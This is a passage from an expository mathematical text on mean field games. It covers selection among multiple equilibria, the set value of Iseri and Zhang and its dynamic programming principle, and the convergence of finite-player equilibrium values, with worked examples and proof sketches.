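So $\beta^\infty$ must be a minimiser of $J$ with probability one. Every minimiser of $J$ gives the mean of a mean field equilibrium. Other equilibria may correspond to a maximum of $J$ or to a local minimum that is not global, and the finite games do not converge to those. For almost every starting mean, the minimiser is unique and the equilibria of the finite games converge to it. The same theorem holds for vanishing common noise, where there is no remainder.

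### The selected equilibria of the target game

In the target game, the optimal control in the limit is constant. With $T=1$ and a starting mean $m_0$, the problem is to choose the final mean $m$ that minimises

$$\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{2}+\frac{m^2}{2}-\ln\cosh(2m).$$

For $m_0=0$ this is $m^2-\ln\cosh(2m)$. Its derivative, $2m-2\tanh(2m)$, vanishes at the three equilibria. The table compares this cost with the average cost per player in each equilibrium, leaving out the part due to noise and the spread of starting positions, which is the same in all three.

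| Starting mean | Final mean | Average cost per player | Cost in the control problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.958$ | 0.917 | $-0.327$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.958 | 0.917 | $-0.327$ |
| 0.2 | $-0.830$ | 1.062 | $-0.127$ |
| 0.2 | $-0.103$ | 0.092 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 1.073 | 0.762 | $-0.510$ |

From a mean of 0, the finite games converge to the two outer equilibria, although the average player does better in the middle one. The middle equilibrium is a local maximum of the control problem, where the second derivative is $2-4=-2$. From a mean of $0.2$, the finite games converge to the right-hand equilibrium. The left-hand one is a local minimum but not the global one, even though repeated best responses that start nearby converge to it. In the bank game, by contrast, every equilibrium that is stable under repeated best responses is a limit of the finite games.

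The theorem also rules out most of the weak equilibria of the previous section as limits. If a coin toss at time $1/2$ decides the direction, the final mean is $\pm0.517$, which does not minimise the control problem, so exact open-loop equilibria do not converge to this equilibrium.

The equal split between the outer equilibria follows from symmetry. If the players' average starting position is distributed symmetrically around 0, changing the sign of every starting position and every noise gives the same game, so the mean is equally likely to finish on either side. Without this symmetry, the theorem still shows that the limit lies on the two outer equilibria, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

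The target game satisfies the theorem's conditions if $s>0$:

- With $g(m)=-\ln\cosh(2m)$, the functions $g'=-2\tanh(2m)$, $g''=-4/\cosh^2(2m)$ and $m\,g''$ are bounded and Lipschitz.
- $g$ is even and concave, and $g''+2$ is negative for $|m|<0.441$ and non-negative elsewhere, so the control problem has exactly two minimisers from 0.
- The number of players is at least 4, the largest value of $|g''|$, which gives a unique equilibrium in the finite game.

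The theorem applies to open-loop controls and to players who include their own position in the mean. Cecchin and Dianetti's main model has a running cost on the position, which the target game lacks, but they note that the same arguments work without it.

They also give an example in several dimensions, where players start around the origin and the costs depend only on the mean's distance from the origin, so the minimisers form a sphere. As $N$ grows, the population moves from the origin in a uniformly random direction, and the equilibrium in which it stays there is not a limit of the finite games. Before this work, full convergence results with several equilibria existed only for the two-state game and the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom. The conjecture that finite games converge to minimisers in all potential mean field games is still open.

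### Trembling hands

Graber proposes a criterion based on Selten's 1975 idea of keeping only those equilibria of a finite game that survive when players make every possible mistake with a small probability. A continuous-time game has too many strategies for this, so Graber lets the players choose their optimal velocities and adds a small Brownian motion to each path.

With noise, the players in Graber's class of games react to the current expected value of $\sigma$, the number that summarises the final distribution. For a population of $N$ points, this value solves a transport equation with a diffusion term, and it converges to the entropy solution as the noise vanishes. The error, integrated over all starting positions, may grow exponentially with $N$, so Graber takes noise of strength $\varepsilon^N$. The $N$-th root of the error is then at most of order $\varepsilon$ for any number of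 players.

The number that the entropy solution selects may not belong to an equilibrium. Suppose that players pay $\int_0^Ta_t^2/2\,dt+\sigma X_T$, where $\sigma$ is 1 if their final mean position is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Their best choice is to move left at speed $\sigma$. If the mean starts at $\xi$ between 0 and $T$, players who expect $\sigma=1$ bring it below 0, and players who expect $\sigma=0$ leave it above 0. Neither expectation is correct, so there is no equilibrium. The entropy solution is $\sigma=\xi/T$, which brings the mean exactly to 0, where $\sigma$ jumps. Graber's error estimate excludes this example because it requires $\sigma$ to depend smoothly on the distribution, but he notes that in general the entropy solution may not give an equilibrium. He conjectures that it does, from almost every starting population, if the optimal velocity increases with $\sigma$ and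 each of its components depends only on the same component of the position.

Discontinuous games can also have finite-player equilibria that do not converge to any mean field equilibrium. Suppose $T=1$ and the jump is reversed, so that $\sigma=1$ if the mean of the other players is negative. If 50 players start at 2 and 51 start at $-1$, it is an equilibrium for the first group to move to 1 and the second to stay. The final positions add up to $-1$, so a player at 1 sees the others add up to $-2$ and moves left, while a player at $-1$ sees them add up to 0 and stays. As the population grows, the two groups still react to different values of $\sigma$, which cannot happen in the mean field game. Graber excludes such equilibria by having players include themselves in the mean, so that everyone calculates the same $\sigma$.

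### Does the perturbation decide the answer?

Graber stresses that selection principles are not unique and that each is a modelling choice. Other kinds of random perturbation can select other equilibria. The target game supports this objection, because small changes in the assumptions are enough to bring back the middle equilibrium:

- If there is no noise and everyone starts at 0, standing still costs nothing. It is then an exact equilibrium for every $N$.
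- If there is noise but each player sees only their own position, nobody can react to a chance drift of the mean. When the starting positions are symmetric around 0 and $N$ is large, the finite game has an exact equilibrium in which everyone steers almost as in the middle equilibrium.
- If players ignore gains of order $1/N$, steering towards 0 is good enough.

The noise in a finite game is part of the model, not added to choose an equilibrium. Once the model specifies the players' individual noise and what they observe, the limit of the exact equilibria is a mathematical question. Different selection methods also agree where more than one applies. In the linear-quadratic games, vanishing common noise and large finite games select the same equilibria. In the two-state game, the closed-loop equilibria also converge to the minimiser of a control problem. Away from the exceptional starting means,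 a small change in the starting mean does not change which equilibrium these methods select.

This defence works only if the modeller knows what the players observe and whether they respond to very small gains. With 100 players, a player in the middle equilibrium who ignores the drift of the mean loses about $0.01$, while a player at 0 does about $0.92$ worse in either outer equilibrium than in the middle one.

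## The set value and its dynamic programming principle

Iseri and Zhang keep all the equilibria instead of selecting one, and study the set of values that players can have in them, which they call the set value of the game. In the target game with $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, $T=1$ and a starting mean of 0, each of the three equilibria, with targets $0$ and $\pm1.915$, gives the player's value as a function of their starting point.

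Players care about their costs, so they have no reason to prefer one of two equilibria with the same value function. The set of values can be much smaller than the set of equilibria. The game with free velocities and terminal cost $-M\,X_T$ has infinitely many equilibria but only three value functions. If all costs are constant, every control is an equilibrium and there is only one value. All optimal controls in a control problem have the same cost, so finding one is enough, but in a game another equilibrium may be better for everyone. Iseri and Zhang therefore suggest finding all possible values and then one approximate equilibrium for each. They leave open which value the players should aim for.

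The set value exists and is unique by definition, since it is the set of all equilibrium values and may be empty. Existence and uniqueness are therefore not strong results by themselves. If every starting time and distribution has exactly one equilibrium, the set contains only the function $U(t,\cdot,m)$ that solves the master equation. The master equation came from the dynamic programming principle for $U$, and Iseri and Zhang show that the set value also satisfies a dynamic programming principle.

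### Repeated games and finite-player games

The idea comes from economics. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied players who repeat the same game forever and see only a random signal of one another's actions. These players maximise payoffs. Because the game ahead is the same in every period, the set $V$ of equilibrium payoffs does not change over time. A list of payoffs $v=(v_1,\dots,v_N)$ belongs to $V$ exactly when there are actions $a$ for today and, after each signal $z$, payoffs $w(z)\in V$ for the rest of the game, such that

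$$v_i=(1-\delta)\,g_i(a)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_i(z)\,\big|\,a\big]$$

and no player gains by changing their own action today. Here $g_i$ is today's payoff and $\delta$ is the weight on the future. There is also a converse, called self-generation. If $W$ is a bounded set of payoffs and every element of $W$ satisfies this condition with future payoffs from $W$ itself, then all of $W$ consists of equilibrium payoffs. Abreu and colleagues used these facts to compute $V$ by iteration and to show that it grows with $\delta$.

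Feinstein, Rudloff and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums*, extended the approach to games with $N$ players, a finite horizon and a state that changes over time. Their set depends on the time and the state, and each element is a list of $N$ costs.

They also explain why one cannot keep only the Pareto-optimal equilibria, those in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Combining two of their small games illustrates the problem. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and each pair of choices leads to a different subgame with a better and a worse equilibrium.

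| Choices | Costs in the better equilibrium | Costs in the worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

If the players always expect the better equilibrium, each prefers 1 whatever the other does, and each has a cost of 3. If they always expect the worse one, both choose 0 and each has a cost of 2. They do best if they expect the better equilibrium when both choose 0 and the worse one otherwise, because then both choose 0 and each has a cost of 1. Discarding the worse equilibria of the subgames leaves only the outcome in which each has a cost of 3. In a mean field game, a single player's deviation cannot trigger a worse continuation, but the continuation that players expect still affects where the population goes.

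### The raw set value

Iseri and Zhang begin with discrete times $0,1,\dots,T$ and finitely many states. A player at $x$ who takes action $a$ when the population has distribution $m$ incurs a running cost $F(t,x,m,a)$ and moves to each state $y$ with positive probability $q(t,x,m,a;y)$. At time $T$ the player incurs a terminal cost $G(x,m)$. A state-dependent control $\alpha$ prescribes an action $\alpha(t,x)$ for each time and state. If every player uses $\alpha$, the population distribution follows a flow $m^\alpha$.

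Let $J(t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)$ be the expected cost from time $t$ of a player who starts at $x$ and uses $\beta$ while everyone else uses $\alpha$. The control $\alpha$ is an equilibrium from $(t,m)$ if

$$J(t,m,\alpha;x,\alpha)\le J(t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }\beta.$$

The raw set value contains the value functions of all these equilibria:

$$\mathbb V_0(t,m)=\big\{J(t,m,\alpha;\cdot,\alpha)\;:\;\alpha\text{ is an equilibrium from }(t,m)\big\}.$$

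Their main example has two states, a lower and an upper one, and times 0, 1 and 2. At time 0, players pay nothing and move to either state with probability one half, whatever they do. At time 1, each player chooses a number $a$ between $0.1$ and $0.9$, pays $a(1-a)$, and moves to the lower state with probability $a$. At time 2, everybody pays $M$, the share of the population in the lower state. (Iseri and Zhang write the terminal cost as the share in the player's own state, but their calculation uses the share in the lower state.)

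No player can influence $M$, so each minimises $a(1-a)$. The minimum is $0.09$, at $a=0.1$ and $a=0.9$. With state-dependent controls, all players in the same state at time 1 choose the same number, and each state holds half the population. If everyone chooses $0.1$, then $M=0.1$. If the players in one state choose $0.1$ and those in the other choose $0.9$, then $M=0.5$, and if everyone chooses $0.9$, then $M=0.9$. The raw set value at time 0 therefore consists of three constant functions, with values $0.19$, $0.59$ and $0.99$.

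The elements of the set are functions of the state because all players are in the same equilibrium, wherever they start. If we collected the possible values for each state separately, both states would have the values $0.19$, $0.59$ and $0.99$ at time 1. Nothing would then rule out a value of $0.19$ in the lower state together with $0.59$ in the upper one, even though $0.19$ requires everyone to choose $0.1$ and $0.59$ requires the players in one of the states to choose $0.9$. Since players reach each state with probability one half, this combination would give $0.39$ at time 0, which is not the value of any equilibrium.

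### Dynamic programming for exact equilibria

Take a time $r$ between $t$ and $T$, and stop the game there with a terminal cost $\psi(X_r)$. Let $J_r(\psi;t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)$ be the cost of a player in this shorter game. The dynamic programming principle for the raw set value is

$$\mathbb V_0(t,m)=\Big\{J_r(\psi;t,m,\alpha;\cdot,\alpha)\;:\;\psi\in\mathbb V_0\big(r,m^\alpha(r)\big)\text{ and }\alpha\text{ is an equilibrium of the shorter game with terminal cost }\psi\Big\}.$$

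When the equilibrium is always unique, this is the usual principle, with $U(r,\cdot,m^\alpha(r))$ as the terminal cost.

The two conditions depend on each other. The function $\psi$ has to be a possible value at the distribution $\alpha$ leads to, and $\alpha$ has to be optimal for players who expect $\psi$. In the target game with $r=1/2$, if the population's mean is 0 at time $1/2$, the rest of the game has three equilibria, with targets $0$ and $\pm1.551$. But players who expect a target of $1.551$ steer towards it from the start, so the mean at time $1/2$ is $0.388$. From there the only equilibrium has a target of about $1.89$. Only the targets $0$ and $\pm1.915$ satisfy both conditions.

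Iseri and Zhang prove the principle by pasting controls together at time $r$ and cutting them apart again.

**Pasting.** Let $\alpha$ be an equilibrium of the shorter game with terminal cost $\psi$, and let $\alpha'$ be an equilibrium from $(r,m^\alpha(r))$ with value function $\psi$. Let $\hat\alpha$ follow $\alpha$ before time $r$ and $\alpha'$ from then on. A player who switches from $\hat\alpha$ to another control $\beta$ does not change the population's flow. Because $\alpha'$ is an equilibrium, this player's expected cost from time $r$ on is at least $\psi(X_r)$. Hence

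$$J(t,m,\hat\alpha;x,\beta)\;\ge\;J_r(\psi;t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)\;\ge\;J_r(\psi;t,m,\alpha;x,\alpha)\;=\;J(t,m,\hat\alpha;x,\hat\alpha).$$

The second inequality holds because $\alpha$ is an equilibrium of the shorter game. So $\hat\alpha$ is an equilibrium from $(t,m)$, and its value function is the one on the right-hand side of the principle.

Let $\alpha$ be an equilibrium from $(t,m)$, and cut it at a later time $r$. Let $\psi(y)$ be the cost from time $r$ on for a player who is at $y$ at time $r$ and uses $\alpha$. Nobody gains by using a different control before time $r$ and returning to $\alpha$ afterwards, so $\alpha$ is an equilibrium of the game on $[t,r]$ with terminal cost $\psi$.

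It remains to show that $\alpha$ is also an equilibrium from time $r$. Let $v(y)$ be the least cost from time $r$ on against the same flow, so that $v\le\psi$. Nobody gains by using $\alpha$ until time $r$ and an optimal control afterwards, so

$$\sum_y\mathbb P(X_r=y)\,\big(\psi(y)-v(y)\big)\le0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, and every state has positive probability, so $\psi=v$ in every state. Therefore $\psi\in\mathbb V_0(r,m^\alpha(r))$.

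The last step needs the transition probabilities to be positive. If no player could reach some state at time $r$, an equilibrium could prescribe a suboptimal action there without lowering any player's payoff, and $\psi$ would not be an equilibrium value in that state. Feinstein and colleagues make the same assumption for finitely many players. They note that without it every pasted control is still an equilibrium, but the game may have other equilibria that pasting does not produce.

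### Approximate equilibria

The raw set value has two defects. The first is that it can be empty for trivial reasons. Suppose a single player may choose any positive number, and the cost is the number chosen. The infimum of the cost is 0, so the control problem has value 0, but no choice attains it and the raw set value is empty.

The raw set value can also change abruptly when the game changes slightly. In the two-state example, add $\delta a$ to the cost of choosing $a$. If $\delta>0$, however small, $0.1$ is the only optimal choice and the only value is $0.19+0.1\delta$. If $\delta<0$, the only optimal choice is $0.9$ and the only value is $0.99+0.9\delta$. The game has all three values only when $\delta=0$. A small change in the starting distribution can have the same effect. With $T=1$, the target game has two equilibria from a starting mean of $0.533$, and one of them disappears if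 the mean is slightly larger. Iseri and Zhang could not even prove that the raw set value is a measurable function of the distribution.

They therefore build the set value from approximate equilibria. In the discrete model, a control $\alpha$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if no player in any state can lower their cost by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathbb V^\varepsilon(t,m)$ be the set of functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, in every state, from the cost $J(t,m,\alpha;\cdot,\alpha)$ of some $\varepsilon$-equilibrium $\alpha$. The set value is

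$$\mathbb V(t,m)=\bigcap_{\varepsilon>0}\mathbb V^\varepsilon(t,m).$$

For the player who chooses a positive number, the set value is {0}. The raw set value is empty, and so is its closure, so this example also shows that the set value can be larger than the closure of the raw set value.

Approximate equilibria are also less sensitive to changes in the costs. In the two-state example with the extra cost $\delta a$, the sets $\mathbb V^\varepsilon$ contain all three original values as long as $0.9|\delta|\le\varepsilon$. But for a fixed $\delta\ne0$, only one value remains as $\varepsilon\to0$. The set value therefore also jumps at $\delta=0$, and we recover all three values only by letting $\delta$ tend to 0 before $\varepsilon$. The order of the limits matters in the same way when the number of players grows.

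In some games exact equilibria are enough. Feinstein and colleagues show that their set of exact equilibrium values is compact if the action sets are compact and the costs and transition probabilities are continuous in the actions. Averboukh and Mayorga prove that the set of exact equilibrium values is closed in their games, where players move with individual noise in a periodic space and have convex steering costs.

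### Dynamic programming for approximate equilibria

The principle for the set value allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in each condition. A function $\varphi$ belongs to $\mathbb V(t,m)$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a terminal cost $\psi$ and a control $\alpha$ such that

- $\psi\in\mathbb V^\varepsilon\big(r,m^\alpha(r)\big)$,
- $\alpha$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the shorter game with terminal cost $\psi$, and
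- $|\varphi(x)-J_r(\psi;t,m,\alpha;x,\alpha)|\le\varepsilon$ for every $x$.

To prove that such a $\varphi$ belongs to the set value, one pastes controls as before. Suppose the conditions hold with $\varepsilon/4$ in place of $\varepsilon$. A player who deviates from the pasted control gains at most $\varepsilon/4$ before time $r$ and at most $\varepsilon/4$ afterwards. The function $\psi$ differs from the actual continuation cost by at most $\varepsilon/4$, and this error enters twice, once in the deviating player's cost and once in the cost of not deviating. The four terms add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the pasted control is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

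In the other direction, an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium from time $t$ only guarantees that a player's expected loss from time $r$ on is at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss in a particular state could be larger. If every transition probability is at least $c$, the player reaches each state at time $r$ with probability at least $c$, so the loss there is at most $\varepsilon/c$. In the two-state example $c$ is $0.1$, so a control within $0.001$ of optimal from time 0 is within $0.01$ of optimal in every state from any later time. The factor $1/c$ does not matter because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

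This argument does not work if players move on a line or in space, because a player has probability zero of being at any particular point. For their continuous-time model, Iseri and Zhang therefore measure the average loss of the population. A control is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if

$$\int\Big(J(t,m,\alpha;x,\alpha)-\inf_\beta J(t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)\Big)\,m(dx)\le\varepsilon,$$

so a few players may lose a lot. The average loss from time $r$ on is never more than the average loss from time $t$ on, and the proof needs no constant like $1/c$. If almost every player had to be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the set value would be different and might not satisfy the principle.

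The model has bounded and Lipschitz drift and costs, noise that the players do not control, and controls that are Lipschitz in the state, so value functions are Lipschitz too. Iseri and Zhang measure the distance between two functions $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ by $\int|\varphi-\varphi'|\,dm$, so only their values where there are players matter, as Averboukh and Mayorga point out. If all players start at the same point, the set value contains every Lipschitz function with the right value at that point.

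### Different controls, different sets

So far in the two-state example, the controls have depended only on the current state, so players in the same state act alike. Now let the choice at time 1 also depend on the player's state at time 0, and suppose that 30% of the population starts in the lower state. At time 1 there are four groups, one for each combination of starting and current state. The two groups that started in the lower state each contain 15% of the whole population, and the two that started in the upper state each contain 35%.

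Each group chooses $0.1$ or $0.9$, and both choices are optimal for everyone. If the groups that choose $0.9$ make up a share $w$ of the population, then $M=0.1+0.8w$ and every player's value is $0.19+0.8w$. For example, if the players who started in the lower state choose $0.1$ and the others choose $0.9$, then $w=0.7$ and the value is $0.75$. The four groups can produce nine different shares $w$.

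A relaxed control, which assigns a probability distribution over actions, is optimal if it puts all its weight on $0.1$ and $0.9$. The share $w$ can then be any number between 0 and 1, so the values fill an interval.

| What the choice at time 1 may depend on | Equilibrium values at time 0 |
|---|---|
| Current state | 0.19, 0.59, 0.99 |
| Current and past state | 0.19, 0.31, 0.43, 0.47, 0.59, 0.71, 0.75, 0.87, 0.99 |
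| Current state and a random draw | Every number from 0.19 to 0.99 |

The differences remain when approximate equilibria are allowed. With state-dependent controls, half the population is in each state at time 1, so in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium $a(1-a)$ is at most $0.09+2\varepsilon$ in both states. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the choices approach $0.1$ or $0.9$ and the values approach the same three numbers.

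With path-dependent controls, the set also depends on the starting distribution, although the costs and transition probabilities do not. If half the population starts in each state, the possible values are $0.19$, $0.39$, $0.59$, $0.79$ and $0.99$. The starting position matters only because players who are now in the same state can act differently depending on where they started.

Each set in the table contains the one above it, and this is true in general when the costs and transition probabilities depend only on the current state. Against a fixed flow, neither remembering the past nor randomising can lower a player's minimum cost, so a state-dependent equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may use other controls. The best and worst possible outcomes are the same in all three cases of this example. But whether a value such as $0.75$ is possible depends on whether identical players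 can act differently, and the costs do not determine whether they can.

### Why memory adds nothing to relaxed controls

Relaxed controls that depend on the whole path give the same raw set value as those that depend only on the current state. The proof uses the averaging step from Lacker's existence proof. Given a path-dependent relaxed equilibrium $\gamma$, let $\bar\gamma$ be the control obtained by averaging the action distributions of all players who are in the same state at the same time. Since transitions and costs depend only on the current state and the action, the population's flow and average cost stay the same.

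Because $\gamma$ is an equilibrium, the population's average cost equals the average of the least costs against this flow. The least cost from each starting state is the same whether or not players can remember the past. Under $\bar\gamma$, the average cost also equals the average least cost, and no player's cost can be below the least cost, so every player's cost equals it. Hence $\bar\gamma$ is a state-dependent relaxed equilibrium with the same value function as $\gamma$.

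In the equilibrium with value $0.75$, 30% of the players in each state at time 1 choose $0.1$ and 70% choose $0.9$. After averaging, every player chooses $0.1$ with probability $0.3$ and $0.9$ with probability $0.7$. The share in the lower state and the value are still $0.66$ and $0.75$. Without relaxed controls, the only common choice with the same effect on $M$ would be $a=0.66$. Its cost is about $0.22$ instead of $0.09$, so it is not optimal.

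### Finitely many players need memory

In a mean field game, the set value satisfies the dynamic programming principle for both state-dependent and path-dependent controls. In games with finitely many players, Feinstein and colleagues prove the principle for path-dependent controls and show that it can fail for state-dependent ones.

In their counterexample, the last stage of a two-player game has two equilibria, with costs $(0,1/4)$ and $(1/4,0)$ to players 1 and 2. Before that stage, a coin toss sends the state along one of two branches, which later meet again. If controls depend only on the current state, the players cannot use the result of the toss in the last stage, and the equilibria of the whole game have only these two pairs of costs. But if we apply dynamic programming just after the toss, we can choose one equilibrium on the first branch and the other on the second, which gives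 a third pair, $(1/8,1/8)$, in expectation. If the players can remember the toss, they can use it to choose between the two equilibria, and $(1/8,1/8)$ is an equilibrium value of the whole game.

The mean field game avoids this problem because only the individual states are random. The population's distribution at time $r$ is deterministic, so the players have to agree on only one continuation, not one for each random outcome. A state-dependent control is enough to describe that continuation.

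### Open-loop controls

Open-loop controls, which depend on the noise and not on the states, cause a different problem. Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two players and a single state that starts at 0. At time 0, player $i$ chooses a number $a_i$, and at time 1 a number $b_i$. The state becomes $X_1=a_1+a_2+\sigma\xi_1$ and then $X_2=(b_1+b_2)X_1+\sigma\xi_2$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Player $i$ minimises the expected value of

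$$4a_i^2+2a_i+\frac{b_i^2}{2}-X_2.$$

Under open-loop controls, the unique equilibrium has $a_i=-1/2$ and $b_i=\sigma\xi_1-1$, and each player's cost is $-\frac32(\sigma^2+1)$.

We now solve the game backward. If the state at time 1 is $x$, both players choose $b_i=x$ in equilibrium, and each has the value $-\frac32x^2$. With this function as the terminal cost at time 1, the equilibrium choice at time 0 is $a_i=-1$, and each player's cost is $-\frac32\sigma^2-4$. The dynamic programming principle fails, even though both calculations give a unique equilibrium. Without noise, the earlier calculation gives a cost of $-1.5$ and the backward one gives $-4$.

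The costs differ because the other player's $b_j$ responds to a change in $a_i$ only in the backward calculation. Lower values of $a_i$ are more attractive in that calculation because they move $X_1$ further from 0 and the other player responds by making $-X_2$ smaller.

A single player in a mean field game cannot change what the others do, even if they observe the states. Against a fixed flow, open-loop and closed-loop controls give the same least cost. Iseri and Zhang therefore think the set value with open-loop controls may also satisfy the dynamic programming principle. They still use closed-loop controls, because the principle fails for open-loop controls in more general games and because players in practice usually observe states and not the underlying noise.

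## Convergence of finite-player set values

The set value of a mean field game is useful for a large finite game only if the finite game has nearly the same equilibrium values. Iseri and Zhang prove that it does, provided that the two games allow corresponding kinds of control. If the equilibrium is unique, the kind of control hardly matters, because the set contains a single function either way. If there are several equilibria, using kinds of control that don't correspond gives the wrong limit.

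### Finite games with a common control

In the discrete-time model, $N$ players move among finitely many states. Transition probabilities and costs are as before, with the empirical measure $\mu^N$ in place of the population's distribution. Each player sees their own state and $\mu^N$, so a control has the form $\alpha(s,x,\mu)$ and can react to $\mu^N$, which is random. In the mean field game, the dependence on $\mu$ would add nothing, because the flow is deterministic and players can compute it in advance.

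Iseri and Zhang limit how strongly it may react. A control has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|\alpha(s,x,\mu)-\alpha(s,x,\nu)|\le L\,W_1(\mu,\nu)$$

for all times, states and distributions. A control with $L=0$ depends only on the time and the player's own state.

Consider first homogeneous equilibria, in which all players use the same control. A control $\alpha$ with constant $L$ is an $(\varepsilon,L)$-equilibrium if no player can lower their cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another control with constant $L$. Let $\mathbb V^{N,\varepsilon,L}(t,\mu^N_t)$ be the set of functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, in every state, from the players' costs in some $(\varepsilon,L)$-equilibrium.

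Now let the starting distributions $\mu^N_t$ converge to $m$. If the transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the distribution and the action, and the costs are bounded and uniformly continuous in them, then

$$\bigcap_{\varepsilon>0}\bigcup_{L\ge0}\limsup_{N\to\infty}\mathbb V^{N,\varepsilon,L}(t,\mu^N_t)\;\subset\;\mathbb V(t,m)\;\subset\;\bigcap_{\varepsilon>0}\liminf_{N\to\infty}\mathbb V^{N,\varepsilon,0}(t,\mu^N_t).$$

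The upper limit of a sequence of sets contains everything that belongs to infinitely many of them, and the lower limit contains everything that belongs to all but finitely many. The set on the right is therefore contained in the set on the left, so all three are equal. Every value of the mean field game is an approximate equilibrium value of all large finite games, even if players do not observe the population. Conversely, a function that is an approximate equilibrium value for arbitrarily large $N$ with $L$ fixed is a value of the mean field game.

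### Why the order of the limits matters

The theorem fixes $\varepsilon$, then $L$, before letting $N$ grow. The two-state example from the previous section shows why this order matters. In that example, a player incurs a cost $a(1-a)$ to end in the lower state with probability $a$, and the mean field values are $0.19$, $0.59$ and $0.99$.

With $N$ players, a player's own position counts in the final share that everyone pays, so the player minimises

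$$a(1-a)+\frac aN.$$

Choosing $0.1$ is now better than choosing $0.9$ by $0.8/N$. If we fix $N$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to 0, everybody must choose $0.1$, and the only value left is $0.19$. This holds for every $N$, so the other two values are still missing if we then let $N$ grow. If we instead fix $\varepsilon=0.01$, all three values are present whenever $N \ge 80$. Similarly, each finite version of the two-state game of Cecchin and colleagues has one exact equilibrium, while the mean field game can have three.

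The constant $L$ must also stay fixed as $N$ grows. Suppose 10,000 players agree to choose $0.1$ if at least 5,034 of them are in the lower state at time 1, and $0.9$ otherwise. Each player reaches the lower state at time 1 with probability one half, whatever they do, so the count reaches 5,034 about one time in four. The expected cost is

$$0.09+\tfrac14\cdot0.1+\tfrac34\cdot0.9=0.79,$$

and no player can save more than $0.00008$ by deviating. If the threshold moves towards one half at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, the same works for any large $N$. Yet $0.79$ is not one of the three mean field values.

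The theorem rules this out because the agreed control jumps by $0.8$ when a single player changes state, so its Lipschitz constant grows with $N$. The chance variation in the share is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so with a fixed $L$ it can change the players' choices only by order $L/\sqrt N$. In the limit they act as if there were no variation.

### The proof

The first step is to show that the empirical measure stays close to the mean field flow. Let everyone use $\alpha$ except one player, who uses $\beta$, and let $m^\alpha$ be the flow that a continuum of players using $\alpha$ would generate from $m$. Write $e_s$ for the expected distance between $\mu^N_s$ and $m^\alpha(s)$, measured as the sum over states of the absolute differences. (With finitely many states this distance is equivalent to $W_1$.)

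Given the states at time $s$, the players move independently. With $k$ states, chance therefore adds at most $\sqrt{k/N}$ to the distance at time $s+1$. The deviating player changes the expected shares by at most $2/N$ in total. The remaining difference comes from the error that already exists at time $s$, which affects where players are, how they respond and how they move. If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities, then

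$$e_{s+1}\le\big(1+K(1+L)\big)\,e_s+\sqrt{\frac kN}+\frac2N.$$

There are finitely many steps, so at every time

$$e_s\le C_L\,\theta_N,\qquad\theta_N=W_1(\mu^N_t,m)+\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

The constant $C_L$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$, $\beta$ or which player deviates, but it increases with $L$, so the argument would fail for a control that gets steeper as $N$ grows. The distribution of the deviating player's state is also within $C_L\theta_N$ of its mean field counterpart.

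Because the costs are continuous, the estimate implies that the deviating player's cost in the finite game differs from $J(t,m,\alpha;x,\beta)$ by at most $\rho_L(\theta_N)$, where $\rho_L(\theta) \to 0$ as $\theta \to 0$. The least cost a deviator can achieve also differs from its mean field counterpart by at most $\rho_L(\theta_N)$.

Both inclusions have short proofs. For the one on the right, take $\varphi\in\mathbb V(t,m)$ and $\varepsilon>0$. The mean field game has an $\varepsilon/2$-equilibrium $\alpha$ that depends only on time and state and whose cost is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\varphi$. If all $N$ players use $\alpha$, none can lower its cost by more than $\varepsilon/2+2\rho_0(\theta_N)$. This bound is below $\varepsilon$ for all large $N$, so $\varphi\in\mathbb V^{N,\varepsilon,0}$ for all such $N$.

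For the inclusion on the left, suppose that for some $L$ the function $\varphi$ is a value of $(\varepsilon/2,L)$-equilibria $\alpha_N$ for infinitely many $N$. Pick one large $N$ from these and replace the random measure in the control by the deterministic flow:

$$\tilde\alpha(s,x)=\alpha_N\big(s,x,m^{\alpha_N}(s)\big).$$

A continuum of players using $\tilde\alpha$ generates the same flow as one using $\alpha_N$. By the cost estimate, $\tilde\alpha$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the mean field game whose cost is within $\varepsilon$ of $\varphi$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, $\varphi$ belongs to $\mathbb V(t,m)$.

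The proof does not require the controls $\alpha_N$ to converge, so it does not need the compactness argument that Lacker uses for discontinuous controls. Influential players are not an obstacle either, because for fixed $L$ one player changes the empirical measure by at most order $1/N$, and hence every other player's control by at most order $L/N$.

### Players who move in space

Iseri and Zhang prove the same two inclusions for players who move in $\mathbb R^d$ with independent noise they cannot control and who again use a common control. They assume that the drift and costs are bounded and Lipschitz and that the starting positions have a bounded mean square. Equilibrium now means that the players' average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, as in the continuous-time definition of the set value.

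The sampling error is larger in $d$-dimensional space than among finitely many states, so the term $1/\sqrt N$ in $\theta_N$ becomes $N^{-1/\max(d,3)}$. To prove the estimate on the empirical measure, Iseri and Zhang first let the players respond to the deterministic flow, which makes them independent, and then correct for the difference in drift. Each player has weight $1/N$, so the correction is an average over the players, and the deviator contributes only $1/N$ to it.

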